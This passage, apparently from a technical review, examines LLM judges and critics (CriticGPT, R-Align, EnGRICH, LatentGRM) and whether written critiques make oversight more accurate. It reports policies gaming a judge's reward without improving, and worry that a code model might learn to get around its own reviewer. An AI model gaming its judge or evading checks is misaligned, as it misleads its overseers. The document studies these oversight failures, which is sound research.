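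CriticGPT had trained mostly on inserted bugs, so bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own are a fairer test. For this test, the researchers used ChatGPT answers in which an earlier contractor had found a clear problem. Raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to a contractor's 62.8 percent of the time and to an ordinary ChatGPT critique 62.7 percent of the time.

In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments but less often added them. These teams wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone. Their critiques had fewer nitpicks and invented problems than CriticGPT's, but more than those of contractors working alone. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted contractors in 60.4 percent of cases, which is no better than CriticGPT's own result,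 so the contractors on these teams mainly helped by removing false complaints.

In one published example, the task is to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path begins with "/safedir". One of CriticGPT's comments is that a similarly named folder would pass this check, which anyone can confirm by trying /safedir2. Another is that the function opens files only for reading, although the task didn't require more. The two comments sound equally serious, and a reviewer has to work out that only the first matters.

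McAleese and colleagues also looked for the gap that Saunders and colleagues measured, and found cases of the opposite. They trained classifiers to say whether someone had inserted a bug in a piece of code. In the 10 percent of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still found the inserted bug about 54 percent of the time. So text can also contain knowledge that a score lacks. The comparison favors the critics, though, because a critique can name several suspected bugs and gets credit if one is right, while the classifier gives only one answer.

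### Why 24 percent against 6 percent isn't a fair comparison

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique in view. In 24 percent of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate replication without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to 6 percent of "flawless" answers.

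It would be easy to conclude that critiques make reviewers four times as good at finding serious problems. But the 24 percent covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6 percent apparently covers "flawless" answers in general. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{flagged})=P(\text{bad})\times\frac{P(\text{flagged}\mid\text{bad})}{P(\text{flagged})}$$

Suppose that 6 percent of all answers are bad enough for any second reviewer to notice, and that CriticGPT flags a quarter of all answers, including every bad one. Then 24 percent of the flagged answers are bad. Reviewers would get the same result without reading the critiques, because CriticGPT has only chosen which answers to send them. A direct scorer that picked the same answers would be just as useful.

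The instructions may also have made a difference. A reviewer who sees a critique knows there may be a problem and where to look, and may be inclined to agree, whereas reviewers in the replication rated the answer from scratch. To isolate the effect of the text, the researchers could have sent out flagged answers and hidden the critique from a random half of the reviewers. The result shows that the critic is useful for finding bad labels, but not how much the written critiques contribute.

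### Finding more problems without judging better

Most of these experiments are based on the assumption that a reviewer who finds more problems will judge the answer more accurately. McAleese and colleagues tested this directly with programming-contest problems, where automatic tests show which solutions work. Contractors saw one solution that passed the tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the one that worked and couldn't run the code. The critiques made no significant difference to how accurately they chose.

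The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage. They had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard for people to tell apart, but generated only one critique per solution, using an early critic without the search. A better critic might have helped. Still, this test comes closer than any other in their paper to measuring whether critiques make a judgment more accurate, and in it they did not.

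CriticGPT doesn't give code a numerical score, so its accuracy as a scorer is unknown. The tests used only short programs, not multi-file projects or long records of an agent's actions. McAleese and colleagues didn't train a model on the labels that contractors produced with critiques. They assume that catching more bugs would lead to better labels and a better model, but note that a critic could introduce consistent errors of its own.

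The quality of a judge's critiques may be a poor guide to the accuracy of its scores. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured both for the same models in *CRITICEVAL*. They had GPT-4 grade each written critique from 1 to 10 against a reference that human experts had checked, and they compared the models' numerical scores with human ratings by rank correlation (multiplied by 100 in the table).

| Judge | Quality of critiques | Correlation of scores with human ratings |
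|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 7.84 | 63.5 |
| Claude-instant-1 | 5.88 | 42.8 |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | 5.57 | 42.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 5.21 | 51.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.70 | 43.7 |

The strongest model wrote the best critiques and gave the most accurate scores, but the other models ranked differently on the two tasks. Claude-instant-1 wrote better critiques than GPT-3.5-turbo but gave less accurate scores. Mistral-7B wrote weaker critiques than Qwen-72B-Chat, but its scores were about as good.

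### Explanations that hide mistakes

Critiques can also make people worse at checking. The usual worry is over-reliance, or accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured this in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They recruited 162 people online and divided them into three equal groups. Each participant judged 15 answers that a model had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw only a language model's explanation of the answer.

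The groups' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, but the people with explanations accepted far more answers (86.5 percent, compared with 71.5 percent for the full article and 64.7 percent for the paragraphs). If exactly 30 percent of the answers in each group were wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accepted follows from the acceptance rate $a$ and the accuracy $c$:

$$w=\frac12+\frac{a-c}{0.6}$$

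The table shows the results of this calculation, with the corresponding figure for right answers.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Seconds per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 85.7% | 45.8 |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 83.1% | 33.0 |
| Model's explanation | 98% | 60% | 80.8% | 25.4 |

People with explanations worked fastest and felt as confident as the others, but they missed more than half of the errors. Overall accuracy mostly obscures these misses, because 70 percent of the answers were right and a person who accepts nearly every answer judges those correctly.

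The explanations in this study were biased because the prompt told the model to justify the answer, though it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead. But participants had been told that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it was correct, and they couldn't check the explanation against the article. CriticGPT's readers could see the code, and the list of complaints they were given would be more likely to make them reject good work than accept bad work. A critique-first judge can write either a justification or a list of complaints. If it gives a bad step a high score and fluently explains why the step was sensible, its reader is in much the same position as the third group.

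Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, found no such harm to accuracy, but no benefit either. Nineteen students each judged eight answers to maths problems with the answering model's reasoning and eight without it. They were right 80.9 percent of the time with the reasoning and 83.6 percent without it. The difference was four of the 152 judgments in each condition, which could easily be chance. The reasoning did help three language models that judged the same answers without thinking first, raising their average accuracy from 55.0 to 84.8 percent. But when the models could think first, they reached 85.0 percent without seeing the answering model's reasoning. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a justification helps most when it supplies something the reader wouldn't otherwise have.

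They also tested whether training a model on preferences makes its mistakes harder to see. The model judges assessed its answers to grade-school maths problems, first without a justification and then with one. When the model had learned only by imitation, the justifications led the judges to reject 71.7 percent of the wrong answers they had first accepted. After preference training, the figure was 60.2 percent. More polished text could plausibly explain the drop, but the trained model also made fewer mistakes, and those that remained may have been harder to spot. A critic trained to please its readers could develop the same problem. CriticGPT's training offers some protection, because the contractors knew about the inserted bug and could tell whether a critique had found it.

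How a system presents its verdict also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that people over-relied on a fact-checking assistant when they saw its verdict with its evidence and reasoning, or with its confidence. Some other presentations produced no sign of over-reliance. But people can follow a model's mistakes without reading an explanation. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was only 5.3 points and wasn't statistically significant.

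Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe earlier studies in which explanations made people rely more on AI predictions, whether right or wrong. As their title indicates, they think this can be avoided, and they look for the conditions under which people use explanations to check a prediction. One plausible condition is that the explanation shows the reader exactly what to try, as CriticGPT's comment about /safedir2 does.

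Even experts who can check the comments don't always benefit. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study of expert developers who received model-written code reviews. The reviews helped them find additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and did not save them time or make them more confident. The reviews drew their attention to particular parts of the code, which can be a disadvantage if the worst bug is elsewhere.

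### Model judges that read the answerer's reasoning

Language-model judges can be misled in a similar way. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, asked models whether an answer was correct, with and without showing them the answering model's reasoning. The judges gave their verdicts without writing any reasoning of their own.

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the small model Qwen3-8B answered 23.2 percent correctly. When the same model judged those answers, it accepted 57.8 percent as correct without the reasoning and 88.0 percent with it, and its agreement with the truth fell from 58.2 to 33.2 percent. Stronger judges reacted differently. The table uses the published error rates to show results separately for right and wrong answers. The figure before each slash is for judging without the reasoning, and the figure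 after it is for judging with the reasoning.

| Judge | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Agreement with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% / 96% | 50% / 86% | 58.2% / 33.2% |
| GPT-4o | 89% / 83% | 30% / 29% | 74.0% / 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% / 75% | 45% / 23% | 63.4% / 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% / 56% | 29% / 8% | 75.8% / 84.0% |

Claude's agreement rose by 8.2 points, but mostly because it became stricter on a set where most answers were wrong. It also began to reject 44 percent of the right answers. If right and wrong answers counted equally, its accuracy would have fallen from about 81 to 74 percent. DeepSeek's would have risen from 73 to 76 percent.

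On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the bias works the other way. Of the 30 wrong answers, Qwen3-8B passed 12 without seeing the reasoning and 26 with it. Its overall accuracy still rose from 75.2 to 94.6 percent with the reasoning, but 94 percent of the answers were right, so a judge that approved everything would have done almost as well.

Tu and colleagues also added four true but irrelevant statements to the beginning of the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o's pass rate on factual questions fell from 48.6 to 18.4 percent, and DeepSeek's fell from 24.4 to 1.0 percent. Such statements usually had less effect at the end of the reasoning. The judges evidently responded to how coherent the text was as well as to the information it gave about the answer.

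An agent's history often contains the agent's reasons for each action. A step judge that reads them may be more lenient toward an agent that explains its mistakes well. Writing a critique first could protect against this by making the judge check the agent's claims, or the critique could repeat those claims, as StepWiser's did with the claim about Cindy's books. Tu and colleagues did not test which is more likely.

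### A code reviewer in daily use

By 2025, OpenAI had a code reviewer in everyday use as part of its coding system, Codex. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) say that CriticGPT shaped their methods but wasn't suitable for deployment. The newer reviewer can look through the whole code repository and run programs, which in their tests helped a model catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. Some of that gain probably comes from the added information rather than the written critiques.

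They decided that avoiding false alarms was more important than finding every bug, because developers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. In their formula, a comment is worth making if its expected benefit exceeds its costs. With $p$ as the probability that the comment is correct, the condition is

$$p\,C_{\text{saved}}-C_{\text{check}}-(1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}>0$$

which is the same as

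$$p>\frac{C_{\text{check}}+C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{saved}}+C_{\text{false alarm}}}$$

Suppose missing a real bug would waste an hour later, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. The reviewer should then comment if its confidence that the bug is real is above $15/70$, or about 21 percent. It should not comment on a spelling mistake that would waste only four minutes, even if it is certain, because checking the comment would take longer.

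The rule requires a reasonably calibrated probability for each comment. Good writing can make a comment easier to check, but it can't establish whether $p$ is 0.1 or 0.5. Even a critic meant to help people therefore needs an accurate score to determine when to show a comment.

Trębacz and colleagues choose the opposite balance for judges used in training. They try to catch as many potential mistakes as possible and accept more false alarms, since no person has to read them. They warn against using one judge for both purposes. A model trained to satisfy an over-sensitive judge might learn to write overcautious code that frustrates its users.

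In practice, developers change their code in response to 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments. This suggests that many comments are useful, but it doesn't measure how many are right, because developers may follow bad advice or ignore good advice. The rate was 46 percent for code written entirely by Codex and 53 percent for code written by people. Since the same model writes and reviews the Codex code, the researchers watch this comparison for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks. So far they consider the reviewer similarly effective on both.

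They also call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams may treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. When the reviewer misses a bug, there is no critique of it to check, so even the clearest critiques can't protect against this risk. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer changes now need bug fixes after developers merge them, but they give no figures and no comparison with teams that work without the reviewer.

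## R-Align: right verdicts with the wrong reasons

CriticGPT's training rewarded good critiques. Many other judges, including StepWiser, are trained with reinforcement learning that rewards only the verdict, so a correct verdict earns the full reward even if the critique is poor. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons.

In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One reply offers sympathy and a bulleted list of tips, and the other explains the role of the amygdala in stage fright. The judge correctly picks the first reply, but its stated reason is that bullet points are easy to scan, while the reference rationale is that the reply is empathetic. Lai and colleagues use the term "spurious correctness" for such cases, where the verdict is right but the rationale doesn't match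 the reference.

Let $\hat l$ be the judge's verdict, $l$ the correct one, and $v$ equal 1 if the rationale matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. The rate of spurious correctness is

$$\text{S-Corr}=P(v=0\mid\hat l=l)$$

A second measure, the fidelity score, is the share of all verdicts that are correct and come with a matching rationale. It equals accuracy times $(1-\text{S-Corr})$.

Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference rationales. HelpSteer3 is a set of answer pairs with comments from human reviewers, and Gemini merged the comments on each pair into one rationale. RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference have only labels, so Gemini received the correct verdict and explained it. Gemini also decided whether each judge's rationale named the decisive points in the reference, and counted vague rationales as mismatches.

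### Similar accuracy, very different reasons

The table shows accuracy and then spurious correctness, both in percent. RRM-32B is a judge that its developers trained to reason before its verdict.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 78.1 / 5.6 | 92.0 / 1.7 | 62.7 / 1.6 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0 / 11.7 | 92.6 / 3.4 | 64.7 / 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4 / 15.7 | 91.6 / 9.4 | 69.2 / 14.5 |
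| DeepSeek-V3.2, chat | 75.9 / 24.9 | 90.2 / 13.9 | 66.4 / 24.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 / 40.0 | 87.9 / 20.1 | 65.2 / 36.9 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 / 59.0 | 88.5 / 36.7 | 65.1 / 62.4 |

On HelpSteer3, these judges' accuracies are within 4.3 points of each other, but their rates of spurious correctness range from 5.6 to 59 percent. Gemini-3-Pro's very low rates are hard to interpret because it also wrote the references and graded its own agreement with them.

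Lai and colleagues report that models give fewer spurious verdicts when they think before answering. This holds for GPT-5, Claude and Qwen3-4B, but DeepSeek's rate of spurious verdicts rose with thinking on all three benchmarks, including from 24.9 to 29.5 percent on HelpSteer3.

To check Gemini's grading, people compared 53 of Qwen3-14B's rationales with the references. Gemini's decisions agreed well with theirs (F1 of 0.90). But this check tests only Gemini's decisions about whether two rationales match, and the reference may be wrong or incomplete. For PPE-Preference in particular, the reference is Gemini's guess about why someone preferred an answer. A correct verdict with a different but equally good reason may therefore count as spurious.

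### Three properties of a rationale

A rationale can be true of the work, agree with the reference reasons, or cause the score, and each can hold without the other two. In the jacket example, the agent has put size L in the basket instead of M. Suppose the reference rationale mistakenly lists the color as the error because its writer misread the page. The table shows three invented critiques and whether deleting each one changes the score.

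| Critique | True? | Agrees with the reference? | Does deleting it change the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent chose L instead of M. | Yes | No | No |
| The agent chose the wrong color. | No | Yes | No |
| The shop has run out of size M. | No | No | Yes |

R-Align measures only whether a rationale agrees with the reference. If the judge's verdict on the step were correct, R-Align would count the true critique as spurious and accept the false one about the color. When the references are accurate, agreement is good evidence that a rationale is true, but not evidence of what caused the verdict. The judge that praised the bullet points may have preferred the reply for its warmth and then explained its choice poorly. Lai and colleagues conclude that RRM-32B often relies on unreliable heuristics, which is plausible but can't be established from the model's rationales alone.

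A score can also be wrong even when all three properties hold. For example, an accurate complaint about the size could lead the judge to score the jacket step far too low.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B as judges with two different rewards. One version got a reward for every correct verdict. The other, R-Align, got it only if the verdict was correct and another model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged that the rationale matched a reference. The table again lists accuracy first, then spurious correctness.

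| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained as a judge | 72.9 / 45.8 | 82.7 / 24.6 | 62.2 / 45.2 |
| 8B, reward for verdicts | 72.9 / 44.6 | 89.2 / 25.9 | 63.7 / 47.4 |
| 8B, reward for verdicts and reasons | 73.1 / 34.6 | 89.8 / 21.7 | 63.6 / 34.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained as a judge | 74.1 / 40.0 | 87.9 / 20.1 | 65.2 / 36.9 |
| 14B, reward for verdicts | 75.5 / 46.9 | 88.1 / 29.0 | 65.7 / 45.7 |
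| 14B, reward for verdicts and reasons | 76.3 / 29.2 | 92.0 / 14.6 | 65.7 / 26.9 |

Rewarding only verdicts made the 14B judge slightly more accurate, but its reasons matched the references less often. Adding the requirement on reasons lowered spurious correctness by an average of 13 points over the six comparisons with verdict-only training. Accuracy rose by an average of only 0.9 points, mostly because the 14B judge gained 3.9 points on RewardBench 2. The average gain in the other five comparisons was 0.3 points.

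So a judge's rationales can improve a great deal while its verdicts barely change. That improvement may be smaller than it looks. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the references for both training and testing, so R-Align could lower its measured rate of right verdicts with wrong reasons partly by learning which points Gemini tends to include.

### What happens to a policy trained against the judge

A judge's reasons might matter more when its verdicts become the reward for another model. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on open-ended requests. The judge compared each of its answers with one from a different model, and Qwen3-8B got a reward of 1 if the judge preferred its answer and −1 otherwise. They also penalized answers much longer than the comparison answer.

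Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B are almost equally accurate judges, and reward rose steadily in training with either one. The policy's average score on separate tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following also improved with Qwen3-14B, but it collapsed with RRM-32B. The policy had apparently learned to get higher reward from RRM-32B without giving better answers. The two judges differ in size and training as well as in their reasons, so this comparison doesn't show that spurious reasons caused the collapse.

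*R-Align* also reports how well each measure of a judge predicts the average test score of the policy trained against it. The published correlations are far higher for the fidelity score than for accuracy. But they include RRM-32B, a judge with good accuracy whose policy failed, and in such a small group that one judge strongly affects the correlations. The bottom two rows of the table give the correlations without it, for the six judges in the previous table.

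| Measure of the judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, published | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Fidelity score, published | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Fidelity score, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The fidelity score is still the better predictor, but the gap is much smaller. Accuracy looks almost useless in the published figures mainly because of one judge.

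Policies trained against R-Align judges scored higher on average than those trained against verdict-only judges, at 59.7 against 57.6 with the 8B judges and 61.7 against 59.4 with the 14B judges. The policy scored 53.9 before training, and its gains came from open-ended tasks. On maths, science and code, even the policy trained against the best judge scored slightly lower than before training, and better reasons mainly made the losses smaller. On the AIME 2025 maths competition, the policy's score fell from 67.6 percent before training to 58.3 with the 8B verdict-only judge and 64.2 with the 8B R-Align judge.

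### Truncating, corrupting and swapping the critique

To test whether a critique causes a score, an experimenter has to change the critique and have the judge score again. Researchers have rarely done this with judges. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes that the earlier studies it reviews examined whether explanations were coherent or consistent, but not whether they were faithful.

One way to change the critique is to truncate it and force a score. Suppose the jacket judge would give 0.65 with no critique, 0.25 after the sentence about the wrong size and 0.2 after the full text. Most of the drop then comes from that sentence. If the score were 0.2 at every length, it would have been fixed before the judge wrote anything. Another way is to corrupt a key claim, for instance by describing the size as correct. A third is to swap in a critique of another step.

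Corrupting the critique changes its content but keeps its length about the same, so it can separate the effect of the content from the effect of the extra computation that writing allows, which truncation alone can't do. If the score doesn't change after corruption, the result is still ambiguous, because the judge can see the wrong size in the agent's history and may correct for the altered text.

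Lanham et al. (2023) helped establish this approach by altering parts of models' written reasoning and measuring the change in their answers. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used truncation to study how training affects the role of reasoning. If $p_k$ is the probability of the model's final answer after the first $k$ of its $T$ reasoning tokens, their measure of causal importance is

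$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(p_T)\big)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. A score near zero means the model would have given the same answer with little or no reasoning.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks, rewarding only correct answers. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. They also measured sufficiency, which is whether another model gives the same answer when it sees only the reasoning as when it also sees the question. Sufficiency fell on 17 tasks. Where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points.

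These models weren't judges, but StepWiser and R-Align's verdict-only judges trained with the same kind of reward. The judges' critiques might therefore have little effect on verdicts that are easy to reach without them. StepWiser's results suggest that errors in maths aren't always that easy to find, since its 7B judge did much better than the version that wrote nothing.

Yu and colleagues also found that rewarding causal importance and sufficiency along with correct answers raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. A model can therefore learn to depend on its reasoning and make that reasoning easier to check without becoming more accurate.

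### Swap tests on judges

MuseCritic, which judges songs, ranked them less accurately when given a critique of the wrong song, so its critiques affected its scores. Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging in Latent Space*, ran a more controlled swap on LatentGRM, which judges pairs of answers. LatentGRM learns to compress written evaluations into a short series of vectors, and it generates these vectors instead of words before giving its verdict.

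The judge also receives a rubric, a list of criteria for the task. For 398 pairs of answers, the researchers changed one criterion to favor a particular answer, which raised that answer's log-odds by an average of 4.58. They then gave the judge the original rubric but inserted the vectors it had generated under the changed one. The log-odds still rose by 2.75, enough to turn an even chance into about 94 percent. Vectors from a rubric with a reworded criterion had much less effect. The judge's intermediate reasoning therefore influences its verdict, even though people can't read that reasoning.

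LatentGRM was also about as accurate as judges that wrote their evaluations in full. With five votes per pair, the 8B version averaged 69.0 percent over eight benchmarks, compared with 68.1 for a judge that wrote its evaluations and had the same base model and training data. LatentGRM generated about a ninth as many steps and took about a seventh to a sixth of the time. So any benefit from intermediate reasoning doesn't seem to depend on the reasoning being readable when the judge scores. But the compressed judge learned from written evaluations, so readable text may still be useful in training.

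Another kind of test changes the work being judged. *RewardExplainer* (2026) takes a feature that supposedly explains a preference, removes it from the higher-scoring answer or adds it to the lower-scoring one, and rescores the edited answer with the reward model. A developer could test a complaint about the jacket's size by changing L to M in the agent's history. This works even for a direct scorer, which has no critique to alter. It shows whether the feature affects the judge's score, but not whether writing about the feature does.

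### Writing the critique after the score

If a judge gives its score $s$ first and then writes a critique $z$, the probability of the pair is

$$p(s,z\mid x)=p(s\mid x)\,p(z\mid x,s)$$

The critique doesn't appear in the first factor, so it can't make the score more accurate, though it might help a reader as much as one written beforehand. A score-first judge is therefore a useful control. If a critique-first judge with the same training predicts step value no better, its critiques help only with checking. Developers could then generate critiques only for the steps someone wants to review.

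Asking the judge to explain its score afterwards may change how it scores, so the prompt in such a comparison needs careful wording. A reasoning model may also think privately before it gives the score, so its later critique could report the actual reasons for the score.

If a judge commits to a score before writing its critique, the critique risks becoming a defense of that score, because a defense is the easiest text to write. In the study by Irons and colleagues, readers who saw only a justification accepted most wrong answers.

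*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) provides the closest comparison between giving the verdict first and gathering evidence first. Five open-weight judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries. In most experiments, the two summaries were paraphrases of each other by the same model, so neither was really better. One prompt had the judge give a verdict and then a short explanation. Another had it collect quoted evidence for each criterion, score using only those notes, and then give a verdict.

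The judges first saw false labels attributing one summary to a language model and the other to an older method, then saw the correct labels. They changed their verdicts in 76 to 85 percent of cases with the verdict-first prompt, but in only 5 to 22 percent with the evidence-first prompt. Without labels, the evidence-first judges called 82 to 94 percent of the equivalent pairs a tie, while the verdict-first judges almost never called a tie.

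The evidence-first judges were clearly steadier, but writing the evidence first may not be the reason. Their prompt also required quotations, separate scores for each criterion and several rounds of output. The test also doesn't measure accuracy on pairs where one summary is better, so a judge that called every pair a tie would pass.

A third prompt gave the judge a list of criteria but, in its published form, put the verdict before the explanation. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, 9 to 14 percent of outcomes shifted toward it under this prompt, compared with 4 to 11 percent under the plain verdict-first prompt and at most 2 percent under the evidence-first prompt. Listing criteria evidently doesn't help much if the verdict comes before the evidence.

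The judges also changed their explanations when false labels appeared, even when their verdicts stayed the same. Tapwal and colleagues report an average change of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, that would make the old and new explanations nearly opposite in meaning, which is hard to believe when the verdict and the texts are the same. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold.

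LatentGRM provides some evidence that a written evaluation can be useful even when it doesn't influence the verdict. Yuan and colleagues trained a separate interpreter to turn the judge's vectors into a written evaluation, which has no effect on the judge's decision. They had a language model revise 240 answers. The share of revised answers that met every criterion was 34.2 percent when the model had no feedback, 56.7 percent when it read feedback from a judge that writes its own evaluations, and 57.5 percent when it read the interpreter's text.

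A separate test of the interpreter also illustrates how easily a reader could mistake plausible text for a report of the judge's reasoning. The researchers compressed known evaluations into vectors, and the interpreter recovered the judgments on individual criteria from them almost perfectly, with an F1 of 98.9. A version that saw only the task, without the vectors, reached 40.2, yet its wording overlapped with the original evaluations by 63 percent, not far below the interpreter's 79.

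### Training critiques on human reasons

Two other projects use human critiques in training, so the reference reasons depend less on a single model. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RM-NLHF. A correct verdict receives 1 point, plus a bonus if the critique's main arguments overlap enough with those of a human critique. A wrong verdict receives nothing. Because most training pairs have no human critique, a second model learns to predict the bonus for them.

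GPT-5-mini, a small model, graded critiques much more accurately when it had a human critique for reference. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labeled as sound or flawed, it was right 49 percent of the time when it assessed the critique directly and 86 percent when it compared the critique's main arguments with a human critique.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, get more detailed feedback from human critiques. An auxiliary model learns to write a checklist of points that a good critique of a particular pair should cover. A second one then marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If there are $m$ matched, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect points, the critique's score is

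$$q=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

A critique with three matched points, one missing point and one incorrect point gets $6/9$, or about 0.67. As in RM-NLHF, only correct verdicts receive this bonus. When all the judge's attempts at a pair are wrong, the judge also uses the checklist to revise one of them, so that it has a better attempt to learn from.

The table shows average verdict accuracy on seven benchmarks. The first column comes from RM-NLHF's own experiments, which used a different set of benchmarks from the other two columns.

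| Training | RM-NLHF's test, 7B | EnGRICH's test, Qwen3-4B | EnGRICH's test, Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 61.6 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RM-NLHF | 63.4 | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | not tested | 69.2 | 70.3 |

In its original test, RM-NLHF raised accuracy on all seven benchmarks, by an average of about two points. (The published average implies a gain of 3.2 points, but it doesn't match the individual results.) When Li and colleagues repeated the method with two other base models and less data, the gain almost disappeared on one model and became a small loss on the other. EnGRICH improved on verdict-only training by about three points on both models.

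Li and colleagues also removed parts of EnGRICH one at a time, which allows a direct comparison of verdicts and critiques. The last column gives the percentage of correct verdicts whose critiques disagreed with the human critique on the main arguments.

| Version of EnGRICH, Gemma3-12B | Average accuracy | Correct verdicts with unreliable critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 70.3 | 17.1 |
| No guided revision | 69.3 | 19.9 |
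| No bonus for good critiques | 68.2 | 25.8 |
| No critique supervision on pairs without human critiques | 67.4 | 22.1 |
| Checklist writer not updated during training | 66.7 | 23.0 |

The full version has the highest accuracy and the best critiques, and the bonus for good critiques raises accuracy by 2.2 points. But the version without the bonus wrote the least reliable critiques and was still more accurate than two versions that wrote better ones. Accuracy and critique quality can therefore improve together without either reliably predicting the other.

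On a stricter measure, even the full version's critiques weren't especially close to human ones. On pairs that all the judges got right, the F1 for agreement with human critiques was 19.4 out of 100, compared with 15.0 without the bonus.

The effect on policies also varies between experiments. Wang and colleagues trained one policy against RM-NLHF and another against a verdict-only judge, then compared their answers to difficult open-ended requests. The RM-NLHF policy won 52.3 percent of the comparisons and lost 39.4. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the same two methods nearly tied on this benchmark, at 19.7 and 19.2, and EnGRICH scored 21.4. Training with EnGRICH also raised the policy's score for following precise instructions from 84.8 to 87.1 percent, while verdict-only training lowered it to 83.7.

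All of these judges write a critique before their verdict, so the gains show the value of supervising critiques, not of writing them. Wang and colleagues also list direct scorers, which give no written reasons. The 8B scorer Skywork-Reward averaged 68.7 percent on their benchmarks, well above the 7B RM-NLHF judge's 63.4. The 32B RM-NLHF judge averaged 73.0, slightly more than a 70B direct scorer's 71.8. The scorers had different base models and training data, so we can't tell from these figures which design is better, but the smaller pair shows that a model can be more accurate without writing reasons.
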